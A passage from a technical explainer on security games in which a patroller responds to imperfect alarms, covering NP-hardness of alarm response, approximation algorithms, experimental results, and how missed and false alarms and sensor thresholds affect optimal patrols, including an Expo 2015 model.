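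For example, if the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, then H is 3. The patroller starts from the hub, visits the inner targets of the two shorter arms and is back on turn 6. It then walks to the end of the longest arm, reaching the inner target on turn 9, the last turn allowed. It returns to the hub on turn 18 and reaches the outer target of the shortest arm on turn 20. It reaches the outer target of the middle arm on turn 26, which is also the last turn allowed.

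The attack times are chosen so that a route can save every target only if the arms the patroller walks in one go have the same total length as the arms it visits twice. Such a route exists exactly when the puzzle's numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, so a fast method for planning the response would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The puzzle is hard only when its numbers can be very large, and it has good approximations. The proof therefore does not rule out good approximations for trees, though Basilico and colleagues doubt that they can be made arbitrarily precise.

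A stronger result holds for general maps, where the problem is APX-hard. Unless P = NP, there is some fraction below 1 for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that fraction of the best defender's score on every map. The problem is still APX-hard when there is only one signal, all attacks take equally long and one route could save every target.

The planner may have to run the search again for every starting point it considers. Even if it already has a route from one point that saves every target, deciding whether such a route exists from a neighbouring point is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

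These are worst-case results, and they don't mean every large map is intractable. The difficulty comes from the number of targets that share a signal. Adding points that are not targets adds only polynomial time, because the planner needs only the shortest distances between targets. If the planner can influence where the sensors go, it can keep the problem small by having each signal cover few targets.

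It is still unclear how close a fast method can get to the best response. The nearest well-studied problem is the deadline travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman tries to reach as many customers as possible before each customer's deadline. Ren and Salavatipour (2024), in *Approximation Schemes for Orienteering and Deadline TSP in Doubling Metrics*, report that the best polynomial-time method for general maps still guarantees only a fraction of the optimum, which shrinks as the logarithm of the number of places grows. They also give the first method that gets as close as desired to the optimum on maps where distances are roughly like those on a plane, but it takes more than polynomial time.

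Basilico and colleagues saw no direct way to use such methods for alarms, because they thought they would have to run them on every subset of targets. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) suggests a way around this. It proves that finding the best mixed strategy in a zero-sum security game and finding the defender's best reply to known attack probabilities can each be reduced to the other in polynomial time.

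With a single siren, finding the patroller's best route against given attack probabilities is a travelling salesman problem with prizes and deadlines. Each target's prize is its value times the probability that the attacker strikes it, and the patroller tries to collect as much as it can in time. A planner could find a good route against one set of attack probabilities, shift the probabilities towards the targets that the routes so far leave unprotected, and repeat. This method usually still works when each route is only approximately best, so the approximation guarantee for the salesman problem would probably carry over to the alarm response.

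### Fences, roads and loops

Many patrols follow a fence, a road or a perimeter, so it matters whether the problem is easier on a line or a loop than on other graphs. In a 2015 preprint of their paper, Basilico and colleagues stated that it is. They argued that a patroller on a line covers every target between the leftmost and rightmost ones it reaches, so the two end targets determine the covering set. There are few pairs of ends, so the linear program would stay small.

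The argument fails because the patroller can pass a target after the attack there has finished. Suppose targets lie one and two steps to the right of the start, and one, two and three steps to the left, and each attack takes the square of the distance in turns: 1, 4 or 9. The patroller could take either of these routes:

- It goes two steps right, saving both targets there, and then reaches the far left target on turn 7. It passes the two nearer ones on the left too late.
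- It goes one step left, then reaches the second target on the right on turn 4 and the far left target on turn 9. It passes the first target on the right and the second on the left too late.

Both routes have the same leftmost and rightmost targets, but they save different ones in between, and neither set contains the other.

The 2017 journal version no longer makes the claim but keeps two weaker results for lines and loops. A planner can decide in polynomial time whether one route saves every target, and can also find the best single route. To find that route, the planner checks whether one route can save all the targets, drops the least valuable target if not, and checks again. In the small layout, which is a line, this method drops C and leaves the attacker with 0.3, and only a random mix of routes lowers that to 0.23.

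In the journal version, Basilico and colleagues conjecture that finding the best mix on a line is hard, but they leave the problem open. As evidence, they give a family of lines, much like the example above, on which the number of undominated covering sets appeared to grow exponentially up to 23 targets. By 25 targets, their algorithm took too long to finish. *Orienteering (with Time Windows) on Restricted Graph Classes* (2024) proves that a related routing problem, in which each place has both an opening and a closing time, is NP-hard on lines and loops. Targets under an alarm have only a closing time, so the proof doesn't settle the question.

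The conjecture is doubtful for lines on which each edge takes one turn. Having many covering sets doesn't make the problem hard if the planner can find the best mix without listing them all. By the equivalence in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, the planner can do this if it can find the best route against known attack probabilities.

Finding the route with the largest total prize is easy when the points lie on a line. The points the patroller has visited always form one unbroken stretch around its start, so the planner can fill in a table of the largest total prize for each combination of the stretch's two ends, which end the patroller is at, and the turns elapsed. No useful route takes more turns than roughly the square of the number of points, so the table has polynomial size.

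This derivation combines the two papers and appears in neither as a theorem. If it is right, the preprint's conclusion is correct for such lines, although its proof is faulty. A planner with a long fence would then have an exact method, but not the one that Basilico and colleagues tested.

### Visiting orders fixed in advance

For signals that cover too many targets, Basilico and colleagues offer a faster method that finds only some of the routes. It considers only routes that visit the targets in a fixed order, though a route may skip targets. This removes most of the choices, so the running time grows only with the cube of the number of targets.

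The algorithm works backwards through the order and fills in a table. For each target and each number of stops, it stores the route that starts with that target, makes that many stops and has the smallest maximum lateness. Lateness is the arrival time minus the attack time, so a route is a covering route if its maximum lateness is zero or less. The route with the smallest maximum lateness leaves the most time to add a stop at the beginning.

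The algorithm can miss a good route if it uses a bad order of targets. In the layout with a 4-turn attack at C, a patroller at B saves everything by visiting A and then C, but the algorithm misses this route if its order places C before A. So the planner runs the algorithm several times with different orders. Three of them sort the targets by distance from the patroller, by attack time, and by slack, which is the attack time minus the distance. The others are random. All the routes then go into the same linear program.

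The method guarantees only a fraction of the best possible score, and that fraction is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of targets. Suppose every target is worth 1 and one route saves them all, but the algorithm finds only routes that save one target each. The patroller picks a target to save at random and scores 1/n on average, when it could have scored 1. Randomness still helps, because no polynomial-time method limited to a single route can guarantee even this fraction unless P = NP. If the patroller always follows the same route and that route misses a target worth 1, the attacker strikes that target and the patroller scores 0.

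The alternative is a branch-and-bound search, which inserts targets into a growing route wherever doing so seems to leave the most spare time, and can backtrack to try other insertions. With unlimited backtracking it finds every undominated route, and with little or none it is a fast approximation.

### Tests on hard maps

Basilico and colleagues tested the methods on random maps designed to be difficult. Every point was a target with a random value, one alarm signal covered them all, and each edge took one turn to cross. An attack took one turn fewer than the number of targets, so the patroller could protect every target only if it could reach them all without visiting any twice. The maps had between 6 and 50 targets and ranged from sparse to fully connected, with 100 maps for each combination of size and density.

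The exact dynamic program was practical up to about 16 targets. At 20 targets, its average time was below 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, for only one of the six densities. The exact branch-and-bound search exceeded 10,000 seconds with more than 8 targets. These times are for MATLAB code on a 2.33 GHz machine. A modern computer would be faster, but each extra target at least doubles the worst-case work, so a thousandfold speedup would add at most about ten targets.

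Removing dominated sets hardly changed the total time. Few sets remained after the removal, which made the linear program faster, but the linear program already took very little time compared with the search for covering sets.

Another test used several signals, with a random choice of the targets that each one covered. The average times in seconds were:

| Number of signals | 5 targets per signal | 10 targets per signal | 15 targets per signal |
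|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not reported | 17.83 | 510.61 |
| 3 | not reported | 33.00 | 769.30 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 35.35 | 1,066.76 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 52.43 | 1,373.32 |

Going from two signals to five roughly tripled the computing time, while going from 10 targets per signal to 15 multiplied it by 23 to 30. A planner who can replace one vague alarm with several narrower ones should therefore reduce it, and the patroller will also know more about where to go.

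To test the approximations, Basilico and colleagues divided the defender's score by the best possible score, which they knew for maps of up to 16 targets. With fixed visiting orders, the average ratio was above 0.8 for every size and density. Using 50 random orders instead of 10 raised it by only about 0.05. The branch-and-bound approximation did worse on most of these maps, and its average ratio fell below 0.4 for some combinations of size and density.

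A ratio of 0.8 is much better than the guarantee, but it can still mean a serious loss. On the sparser maps, the best defender scored about 0.87, which leaves the attacker 0.13. A defender with a ratio of 0.8 would score about 0.70, which leaves the attacker 0.30, more than twice as much. A planner should look at the attacker's gain as well as the ratio, and use the exact method whenever a signal covers few enough targets to allow it.

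With more than 16 targets, the best score is unknown. It can't exceed 1, so a method's ratio is at least as high as its score. At a given density, fixed orders scored about the same from 20 to 50 targets. The branch-and-bound approximation overtook them on the larger maps, so neither method is best everywhere. A planner can run both and give all the routes to one linear program, which will do at least as well as it would with either method's routes alone.

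Real maps can be much larger than these and still be solvable if each signal covers only part of the site. Basilico and colleagues found an exact solution for a model of Expo 2015 with about 170 targets.

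## Missed alarms: wait at a post or keep patrolling

A patroller's position when an alarm sounds affects how well it can respond, so a planner also has to decide where the patroller should be when there is no alarm. If the alarms never fail, it should wait at one well-chosen post. If they miss some attacks, a patroller that keeps moving may come across an attack that set off no alarm. But it also spends part of its time in places from which it responds poorly to alarms, and the attacker can see when it is there.

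### Alarms that never fail

Let g(v) be what the attacker gains on average if it strikes while the patroller is at point v and both sides play well from then on. The linear program for the signal response game computes this number. The best post, v*, is the point where g is lowest, and g* is the value there. By calculation, the values for the small layout, A — B — w — C, are:

| Patroller's position | g with a separate alarm for each target | g with one siren for all three |
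|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 3/13 (about 0.23) |
| w | 0 | 3/13 (about 0.23) |
| C | 1 | 1 |

B and w are equally good posts under both systems.

In their 2017 paper, Basilico and colleagues prove that no patrol beats waiting at v* if every attack sets off a signal and no signal sounds without an attack. Suppose the patroller moves among several points. It follows its patrol until an attack begins, when the signal sounds at once and it responds from wherever it is. The attacker, who is watching, can therefore wait until the patroller is at the point on its patrol with the highest g, and gain that much. This is at least g*, the lowest value on the map. If the patroller stays at v*, the attacker never gains more than g*.

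For example, a patroller with the siren might alternate between A and B to watch the two most valuable targets. The attacker waits until the patroller is at A, strikes C and gains 0.3. If the patroller had stayed at B, the attacker would have gained only 0.23. Visiting A less often doesn't help, since the attacker can wait as long as it likes.

Basilico and colleagues credit Munoz de Cote and colleagues with the same finding for alarms that each cover a single target. Basilico and Gatti had assumed that the guard stays at a fixed post, and the theorem shows that patrolling would do no better. *Coordinating Multiple Defensive Resources in Patrolling Games with Alarm Systems* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) extends the theorem to several patrollers, each with its own post.

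### Separate alarms that miss some attacks

Now suppose that each target in the small layout has its own alarm, but every alarm misses an attack with probability α.

Waiting at B then leads to a loss of α, because the attacker strikes A and succeeds whenever the alarm there fails. Alternating between A and B still leads to a loss of 0.3, because it leaves C open.

The patroller could also try something in between, such as waiting at B and checking A at random now and then. Let r be the probability that it ever goes to A or C. The attacker waits. If the patroller goes to A, the attacker strikes C and gains 0.3. If the patroller goes to C, the attacker strikes A and gains 1. If the patroller has still gone to neither after a very long time, it almost certainly won't do so in the next two turns, so the attacker strikes A and gains practically α. Altogether the attacker can get as close as it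 likes to

0.3r + α(1 − r)

or more, and this is never below the smaller of 0.3 and α. The attacker's value is therefore

V = min(α, 0.3).

The patroller should wait at B if α is below 0.3 and alternate between A and B if α is above 0.3. No intermediate strategy does better than both.

The calculation assumes the same miss rate everywhere. If the rates differ, the expected loss from waiting at B is the larger of the miss rate at A and 0.3 times the miss rate at C. With a 5% miss rate at A, the attacker has no reason to prefer C unless the alarm there misses more than about one attack in six. The alarm at B doesn't matter while the patroller is standing there, and a miss at A does more damage than a miss at C, so a planner with one good sensor should put it at A.

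### A shared siren that misses some attacks

With one siren for all three targets, the patroller at B can save only one of A and C when the siren sounds, and neither when it fails. Suppose the attacker strikes A with probability 3/13 and C with probability 10/13, as it did against the perfect siren. When the siren works, the attacker gains 3/13 on average, whichever way the patroller goes. When the siren fails, the attacker gains 3/13 × 1 + 10/13 × 0.3, which is 6/13. Its average gain is

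(1 − α) × 3/13 + α × 6/13 = (3/13)(1 + α).

As long as α is no more than 0.3, the patroller can hold the attacker to this amount by going to A with probability

x = (10 − 3α) / (13(1 − α))

when the siren sounds, and to C otherwise. With no misses, x is 10/13, as before. It rises with α because a silent attack costs more at A than at C, and the patroller has to make up for that when the siren does sound.

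At α = 0.3, x reaches 1, so the patroller always runs to A. An attack on A then succeeds only when the siren fails, and an attack on C always succeeds. Either attack gains the attacker 0.3. Alternating between A and B also gains the attacker 0.3, so the best strategy switches at the same miss rate as with separate alarms. Above that rate, waiting gains the attacker α under both systems.

| Miss rate α | Waiting at B, separate alarms | Waiting at B, one siren | Alternating between A and B |
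|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In this layout, giving each target its own alarm lowers the attacker's gain more than eliminating the siren's misses whenever the miss rate α is below 3/13. For example, the attacker gains 0.25 when the siren misses 10% of attacks. Eliminating the misses would lower that only to 0.23, while separate alarms with the same 10% miss rate would lower it to 0.10.

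### How many misses waiting can tolerate

Basilico and colleagues have published two results about missed alarms that seem to conflict. In their 2017 paper, waiting can remain the best strategy when the alarms miss half of all attacks. In their 2016 paper, they state that waiting can be arbitrarily worse than the best patrol for some positive miss rates. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) repeats the 2016 claim.

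Each result shows only that such maps exist, so both can be true. The small layout gives an example of each. If C is worth c instead of 0.3, the attacker's value with separate alarms is min(α, c), by the same argument as above. With c = 0.5, waiting is best until the alarms miss half of all attacks. With c = 0.001 and α = 0.1, waiting lets the attacker gain 100 times as much as alternating between A and B does.

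To show that waiting is optimal on a particular map, the 2017 paper uses a sufficient condition:

(1 − α)(1 − g*) > 1 − g₂*

Here g₂* is the attacker's value when the patroller is at the second-best post and the alarms never fail. The left side is a score that waiting at v* guarantees. The alarm sounds with probability 1 − α, and the defender then scores at least 1 − g* on average. Otherwise, the defender scores 0 at worst.

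No moving patrol can score more than the right side. A moving patroller is sometimes away from v*, and the attacker can wait until then to strike. With perfect alarms, the attacker would gain at least g₂* by doing this. Missed alarms can't reduce that gain, because a patroller with perfect alarms could imitate faulty ones by ignoring some signals at random and continuing its patrol. So the attacker gains at least g₂* against any patroller who leaves v*, and the patroller should stay if the left side is larger.

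Solving for the miss rate gives

α < (g₂* − g*) / (1 − g*).

The 2017 paper applies the condition to two small maps. In both, g* is 0, so waiting is optimal if α is below g₂*. For the second map, the paper gives both g₂* and the limit on α as 0.5. For the first, it gives g₂* as 0.75 but the limit as 0.25. Basilico and colleagues printed the same pair of numbers in their 2015 preprint. The limit of 0.25 fits a g₂* of 0.25, and 0.75 is probably the defender's score at the second-best post, entered by mistake as the attacker's gain. If g₂* were 0.75, waiting would be optimal on that map at miss rates of up to almost 75%, but the paper claims no more than 50%.

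The condition can be far too conservative. In the small layout with separate alarms, B and w are equally good posts, so g₂* equals g* and the condition doesn't guarantee that waiting is still best when alarms can be missed. Yet waiting at B is best up to α = 0.3. The gap arises because the condition allows for a patrol between B and w, even though such a patrol would be pointless, since w is not a target.

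A theorem in the 2016 paper lets the planner ignore such patrols. It shows that the best patrol either stays at one point or visits at least two targets, because a patroller who visits only one target could stay there and protect just as much. The planner can therefore replace g₂* with the value at the second-best target. In the small layout, that target is A, with a value of 0.3, and the condition then gives the exact limit, α < 0.3. This sharper test combines results from the two papers, but neither states it.

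The test also shows that waiting can be worse than patrolling at any positive miss rate. If C did not exist, A and B would be equally good posts, and alternating between them would catch every attack, so waiting at one of them would be worse as soon as alarms could be missed. Basilico and colleagues summarize their results as showing that waiting stays optimal at small miss rates and loses to a repeated tour as the rate rises. This is true whenever the best post is strictly better than the second-best target.

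Whether waiting can be arbitrarily worse also depends on whether the planner measures the attacker's gain or the defender's score. The 2016 paper doesn't prove the claim or specify the measure. With c = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the attacker gains 100 times as much against waiting as against alternating, but the defender scores 0.9 by waiting and 0.999 by alternating. By the imitation argument, no patrol can score more than 1 − g*, and waiting always scores at least (1 − α)(1 − g*). By this calculation, on any map where all targets have the same miss rate, a patroller who waits at the best post gets at least a fraction 1 − α of the best possible score. With a miss rate of 5%, waiting loses at most 5% of that score, and it can be arbitrarily bad for the defender's score only if the alarms miss nearly everything.

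### Why a moving patroller needs memory

If the patroller should move, the planner has to find a good patrol, which is much harder than finding a good post. Suppose the attacker strikes target t while the patroller is at v. In the 2016 model, its expected gain is

α π(t) (1 − P(t, v)) + π(t) Σₛ p(s | t) (1 − Σᵣ σₛ(r)).

The first term is the gain from attacks that the alarms miss. P(t, v) is the probability that the patroller visits t in time if it continues its usual patrol from v. The second term is the gain from attacks that set off a signal s. The inner sum is the total probability of the routes from v that cover t. The planner wants to minimize the largest value of this expression over all targets and all points the patrol visits.

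Both terms count towards the same gain, so the planner must now choose the responses and the patrol together. A target that the patrol seldom visits needs more protection when an alarm sounds. The problem is also no longer a linear program, because P(t, v) multiplies the probabilities of several successive moves. Basilico and colleagues report that software that guarantees the best solution can handle only about 20 or 30 variables, too few even for toy maps.

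The patrols so far are memoryless, or Markovian, meaning that the patroller chooses each move based only on its current position. The 2016 paper states, again without proof, that the best memoryless patrol can be arbitrarily worse than the best patrol with memory.

A line of three points, X, Y and Z in that order, shows why. X and Z are targets worth 1 that take 4 turns to attack, and Y is only a place to pass through. A patroller who remembers where it came from can walk back and forth, return to each end every four turns and catch every attack. A memoryless patroller at Y has to choose between X and Z at random. It does best to choose each with probability 1/2, but it then leaves X unvisited for too long whenever it picks Z twice in a row, so a silent attack succeeds with probability 1/4.

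The difference grows with the length of the line. Suppose the two ends are L steps apart and each takes 2L turns to attack. A patroller that walks back and forth between the ends still catches every attack. A standard formula for random walks shows that a memoryless patroller needs at least 2L² turns on average for a round trip between the ends, whatever probabilities it uses. So for at least one end, if a silent attack begins there while the patroller is at the other end, the patroller catches it with probability at most 2/L, which is 2% when L = 100.

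A patroller could remember its last few moves instead of only the last one, but the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of moves it remembers. For patrols without alarms, *Regstar* (2021) proves that a patroller with finite memory can come as close as desired to the best possible patrol, and Kůr and colleagues say that choosing how much memory to give each place is a hard open problem.

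The 2016 paper shows that even deciding whether some strategy gives the defender at least a certain score is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of storage, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger. The result rests on a 2015 proof by Ho and Ouaknine about routing a drone that must keep returning to each of its targets before a deadline. This is the problem of finding a covering cycle, and the patrolling game becomes the same problem if the alarms never work.

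This is a stronger hardness result than the NP-hardness of answering an alarm. A proposed response route is easy to check by adding up the travel times, because it visits each target at most once. If every map with a covering cycle had one of polynomial length, that cycle would also be easy to check, and the problem would be in NP. So unless NP and PSPACE are the same, the shortest covering cycle on some maps is too long to write out in polynomial time.

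### Searching for a covering cycle

Basilico and colleagues avoid the full problem by considering only two kinds of behaviour in the absence of an alarm: waiting at a post and following a covering cycle. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a set of targets for the patroller to visit while no alarm is sounding.
2. Search for a covering cycle through them. If there is none, go back to step 1.
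3. Compute the best response to each signal from every point on the cycle.
4. Record the attacker's gain at the point where it is highest, and go back to step 1.

When time runs out, the planner takes the strategy with the lowest recorded gain. The planner can stop at any time and still have a usable strategy, because the search includes the best post.

Once the algorithm has fixed the cycle, P(t, v), the hard part of the formula, is known. It is 1 for every target on the cycle, because the patroller always returns in time, and 0 for every other target. The rest is the same linear program as for answering an alarm, with one extra term for missed attacks on targets off the cycle.

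In the small layout, the only covering cycle the algorithm finds with more than one target alternates between A and B. The round trip between B and C takes four turns and an attack takes only two, so every set that includes C and another target fails at step 2. With separate alarms, the loss is 0.3 for the cycle and α for waiting at B. The algorithm keeps the option with the lower loss, which is optimal here.

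The restriction to covering cycles can also exclude the best patrol. Take the line X–Y–Z again, with a separate alarm for each end, and shorten the attack times from 4 turns to 3. The round trip takes 4 turns, so no covering cycle includes both ends. The algorithm therefore has the patroller wait, and the attacker gains α by attacking an end where the patroller isn't. But a patroller who keeps walking and picks an end at random each time it reaches Y catches a silent attack with probability at least 1/2. When an alarm sounds, the patroller can reach either end in time from anywhere on the line. By calculation, this patrol, which the algorithm excludes, lowers the attacker's gain to α/2.

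With n targets there are up to 2ⁿ sets to try, so the order matters when time is short. Basilico and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the order. The first starts from the best post and adds the targets from which the attacker would gain most against the current strategy. It repeats this for each new strategy, so the order changes during the search. The second tries the most valuable targets first, and the third starts with targets that are close together.

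### Tests of the search

Basilico and colleagues tested the algorithm on the same kind of hard random maps they used for alarm responses, with one siren for all the targets. They varied the miss rate from 0 to 0.5 and stopped each search after an hour.

With exact responses, the search finished on maps of up to 10 targets but never on maps of 12. On maps with random distances and attack times, which Basilico and colleagues consider more realistic, it finished with up to 12 targets. The defender's score fell roughly linearly as the miss rate rose. These solutions are exact only among posts and covering cycles with no more visits than the map had points. The search excluded longer cycles because looking for them took so much time that the algorithm found almost none.

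For larger maps, Basilico and colleagues used the fast approximate responses based on fixed visiting orders. On maps with 20 targets, the first search order improved on the best post by up to about 10% when the map had a quarter of all possible edges, and by up to about 35% when it had three quarters. Starting with nearby targets helped only slightly. Starting with the most valuable targets hardly ever beat the best post, although they note that planners often use value as a guide. As the miss rate approached 0, all three orders scored about the same as waiting, as the waiting theorem predicts. With 40 or more targets, no search order found anything better than the best post within the hour.

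The gains at 20 targets probably understate what touring can achieve. To save time, Basilico and colleagues limited cycles on these maps to half as many visits as there were points, so a patroller could tour at most ten targets. A rough calculation for a fully connected map, with random values and a miss rate of 0.5, shows what this costs. On such a map the patroller can save every target when the siren sounds, so only missed attacks matter:

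| What the patroller does while no alarm sounds | Most valuable target left open | Defender's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Waits at the most valuable target | second most valuable | 0.55 |
| Tours the ten most valuable targets | eleventh most valuable | 0.76 |
| Tours all but the least valuable target | least valuable | 0.98 |

The ten-target tour scores 39% more than waiting, close to the 35% that Basilico and colleagues found on slightly sparser maps. The 19-target tour scores nearly 80% more. It is also trivial to find on a fully connected map, because the targets can be visited in any order. A planner whose site has many connecting paths should therefore try a few long tours by hand before accepting the result of a search with a short limit.

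### A post for Expo 2015

In their 2017 paper, Basilico and colleagues also look for the best post in a model of the Expo 2015 site. The model has roughly 170 targets, with about 130 at pavilion entrances and other places likely to draw crowds and about 35 on the main roads. They drew the map from public information and gave each target one of four values based on how many visitors they expected there.

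The attack times were based on how long an attacker would need to get away. Escape is quicker near the edge of the site, so targets there had shorter attack times than those in the middle. The averages ranged from 5 to 7.5 minutes. A guard needed about 7.5 minutes to cross the site, a distance of 1.5 kilometres through a crowd. Panoramic cameras provided the alarms, and most watched more than one target, so an alarm usually left it uncertain which target was under attack.

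The model has a single guard protect everything, so it is a stress test for the algorithm rather than a plan for guarding the fair. The best post was near the centre of the site. The attacker's best targets were popular places that allowed a quick escape.

Waiting at the central post remained optimal in the simulations at miss rates up to about 0.3. Basilico and colleagues consider such a rate unrealistically high for a site with this much equipment, and staged intrusions could cheaply check the site's actual rate. But the limit of 0.3 depends on target values and attack times that Basilico and colleagues set by rules of thumb. In the small layout, the limit equals the value of C, so a planner who overestimates that value by a third overestimates the tolerable miss rate by the same proportion. Before relying on a limit like the one for Expo, a planner should recompute it with lower values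 for the targets that a patrol would leave open.

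## False alarms: which to answer and where to set the threshold

An alarm system that never misses an attack can still be ineffective if it gives false alarms, even very rare ones, because an attacker who is watching can wait for one to draw the patroller away.

In the small layout, A — B — w — C, suppose each target has its own alarm and no alarm misses an attack. Only C's alarm ever sounds falsely, with probability φ in any turn. If φ is 0, a patroller waiting at B limits the attacker's gain to 0. If φ is above 0 and the patroller answers C's alarm, the attacker waits until a false alarm has brought the patroller to C, then strikes A and gains 1. The alarm at A sounds at once, but the patroller can't get back in time.

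If the patroller ignores C's alarm, the attacker strikes C and gains 0.3. Answering it occasionally doesn't help the patroller. If r is the probability that a false alarm ever draws the patroller to C, an infinitely patient attacker gains practically 0.3 + 0.7r, by the same argument as in the layout without alarms. This gain is lowest when r is 0.

By this calculation, the attacker's value jumps from 0 to 0.3 as soon as φ is above 0, whereas with missed alarms it rises gradually with α until it reaches 0.3. Against an endlessly patient attacker, an alarm at C that sounds falsely once in a million turns is no more useful than having no alarm.

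False alarms at B do no harm, because the patroller is already there. False alarms at A draw the patroller away from C, which lets the attacker gain 0.3, but the patroller should still answer them because ignoring A would mean a loss of 1. In a layout this small, a patroller facing a patient attacker should answer an unreliable alarm only if its target is worth more than whatever the trip leaves out of reach.

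The planner can also shorten the trip or slow the attacker down. If a better lock made an attack on A take three turns instead of two, a patroller at C could return in time to stop it, so false alarms at C would do no harm.

### An attacker who can't wait forever

Real attackers have limited patience. Suppose the attacker has H turns in which to strike, and every alarm misses an attack with probability α. Only C's alarm sounds falsely, as before. If the patroller always answers, the attacker waits for a false alarm at C and strikes A when the patroller gets there. If no false alarm comes, it strikes A at the end anyway and succeeds with probability α. Its average gain is

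1 − (1 − α)(1 − φ)^H.

If the patroller ignores C's alarm, the attacker gains 0.3 whatever H is. With α = 0.1 and φ = 0.001, always answering is better only while H is below about 250. If a turn is a minute, always answering stops being better once the attacker can watch for a little over four hours.

The patroller can do better than either rule. An attacker who finally strikes A gains 0.1, so the patroller only has to keep the gain from striking C down to 0.1 as well. Since C is worth 0.3, it can leave one attack in three there unanswered. The alarm misses one in ten, so the patroller needs to answer only 20/27 of C's alarms, or about 74%, chosen at random. By calculation, the attacker's average gain is then:

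| Attacker's patience H | Always answer C | Answer C 74% of the time | Ignore C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 100 turns | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 250 turns | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 turns | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Among rules that answer every alarm at C with the same probability, ignoring them all becomes best when H reaches about 385. These limits depend almost entirely on φH, the number of false alarms the attacker can expect to see while it waits. If φ is ten times as high, the limits on H are about a tenth as high.

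### The general model and its size

Munoz de Cote and colleagues modeled the general problem in 2013 as a partially observable stochastic game. In such a game, the state changes from turn to turn, partly by chance, and a player may see only part of it. Here the state consists of the patroller's position, which alarms are on, and the intruder's target if the intruder has struck. The patroller sees only its own position and the alarms, while the intruder sees everything.

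An alarm that has gone off stays on until the patroller visits its target. This makes ignoring an alarm worse than in the calculation above, because a patroller who leaves a false alarm on at C gets no new alarm if C is attacked later.

The patroller's strategy gives the probability of each move for every combination of its position v and the set S of active alarms. If the intruder strikes target t in that situation, the patroller catches it with probability

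C(v, S, t) = Σ over paths [ ∏ over steps (probability of the move × probability of the alarm changes) ].

The sum runs over all the ways the patroller can reach t within the attack time. An intruder who values the target at r and pays a penalty k if caught stays away if (1 − C)r − Ck is zero or less in every situation, which means C must be at least r/(r + k). With r = 1 and k = 3, a one-in-four chance of capture is enough. The printed constraint adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which must be a slip, because the left side would then always be positive.

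The planner first solves a program to find a patrol that keeps the intruder out. If there is none, the planner solves one program for each combination of situation and target the intruder might choose, and keeps the patrol with the smallest loss. These programs are nonlinear, like the search for the best patrol under missed alarms. Their number also grows quickly, because each added alarm doubles the number of possible sets of active alarms. The small layout has 4 × 2³ = 32 situations and three targets, which gives 96 programs. With 20 alarms, there are over a million situations for each position of the patroller.

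The paper is a two-page abstract and computes no strategies. It leaves for future work how each kind of error affects the best patrol and how to find approximate answers faster. Some of the same researchers later answered part of this for missed alarms. But Basilico and colleagues assume that no alarm sounds without an attack, and *Multi-resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems* lists false alarms as future work. No later paper appears to have solved the patrolling game with false alarms on maps of useful size.

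### What one alarm proves

Guards often start to ignore an alarm because it is nearly always false. Bayes' rule shows how often to expect that. If an attack on C begins in any given turn with probability b, then

P(attack | alarm) = b(1 − α) / [ b(1 − α) + (1 − b)φ ].

With b = 1/100,000, α = 0.1 and φ = 0.001, only 0.9% of alarms are real. Eliminating misses would raise this to just 1.0%, while cutting φ to a tenth would raise it to 8%. When attacks are rare, how strongly an alarm indicates an attack depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

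Fraud detection has the same problem. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) uses credit-card data for one of its tests. The data contain 284,807 transactions, of which 492 are fraudulent by the counts in the paper's table, although its text gives 482. A detector that caught 90% of the frauds and flagged only 1% of the genuine transactions would still be wrong in about 87% of its alerts.

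A low probability of attack doesn't by itself justify staying at B. If attacks came at random, like fires, answering C's alarm would save 0.3 with probability 0.9%, or about 0.0027 on average. The risk of an attack on A beginning while the patroller is at C would be only about 1/100,000, so answering would be clearly right. But if an attacker is waiting for the patroller to go to C, that risk is close to 1. The planner therefore needs to know whether anyone is watching, and can't learn that from the alarm log.

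A second sensor helps in both cases. Suppose C has two sensors with the rates above, their errors are independent, and the patroller answers only if both sound in the same turn. False alarms then fall to one in a million turns, and the probability that an alarm is a real attack is 89%. The pair misses 19% of attacks, but the attacker can still gain only 0.057 at C, less than the 0.1 it can gain at A. Answering alarms becomes worse than ignoring them only if the attacker is willing to wait about 250,000 turns, compared with about 250 with one sensor. If the same deer can set off both sensors, the improvement will be much smaller.

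### Setting the threshold

Many sensors produce a reading, such as the strength of a vibration, and sound an alarm when it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers φ and raises α. A common model assumes that readings follow a bell curve and that an attack shifts the curve upwards by s standard deviations. If F is the standard normal distribution function, then

α = F( F⁻¹(1 − φ) − s ).

A sensor with φ = 0.001 and α = 0.1 has an s of about 4.4. In the layout, C's sensor can miss one attack in three before C becomes a better target than A. If the planner raises C's threshold to that point, φ falls to about 0.00004. Always answering alarms is then better than ignoring them until H reaches about 6,200, and at H = 250 the attacker gains 0.11 instead of 0.30.

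Answering 74% of alarms at random also left one attack in three at C unanswered, but it removed only 26% of the false trips. The higher threshold removed 96% of them because it discards the weakest readings. Raising the threshold is therefore a better way to answer fewer alarms than ignoring some at random, if the sensor allows it.

### Thresholds that deter

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the choice of threshold as an extension of statistical testing. In an inspection game, an operator, such as a state with nuclear material, decides whether to break an agreement, and an inspector checks whether the operator has kept to it. Because a false accusation hurts both sides, the game is not zero-sum, and the shortcuts for patrolling games do not apply.

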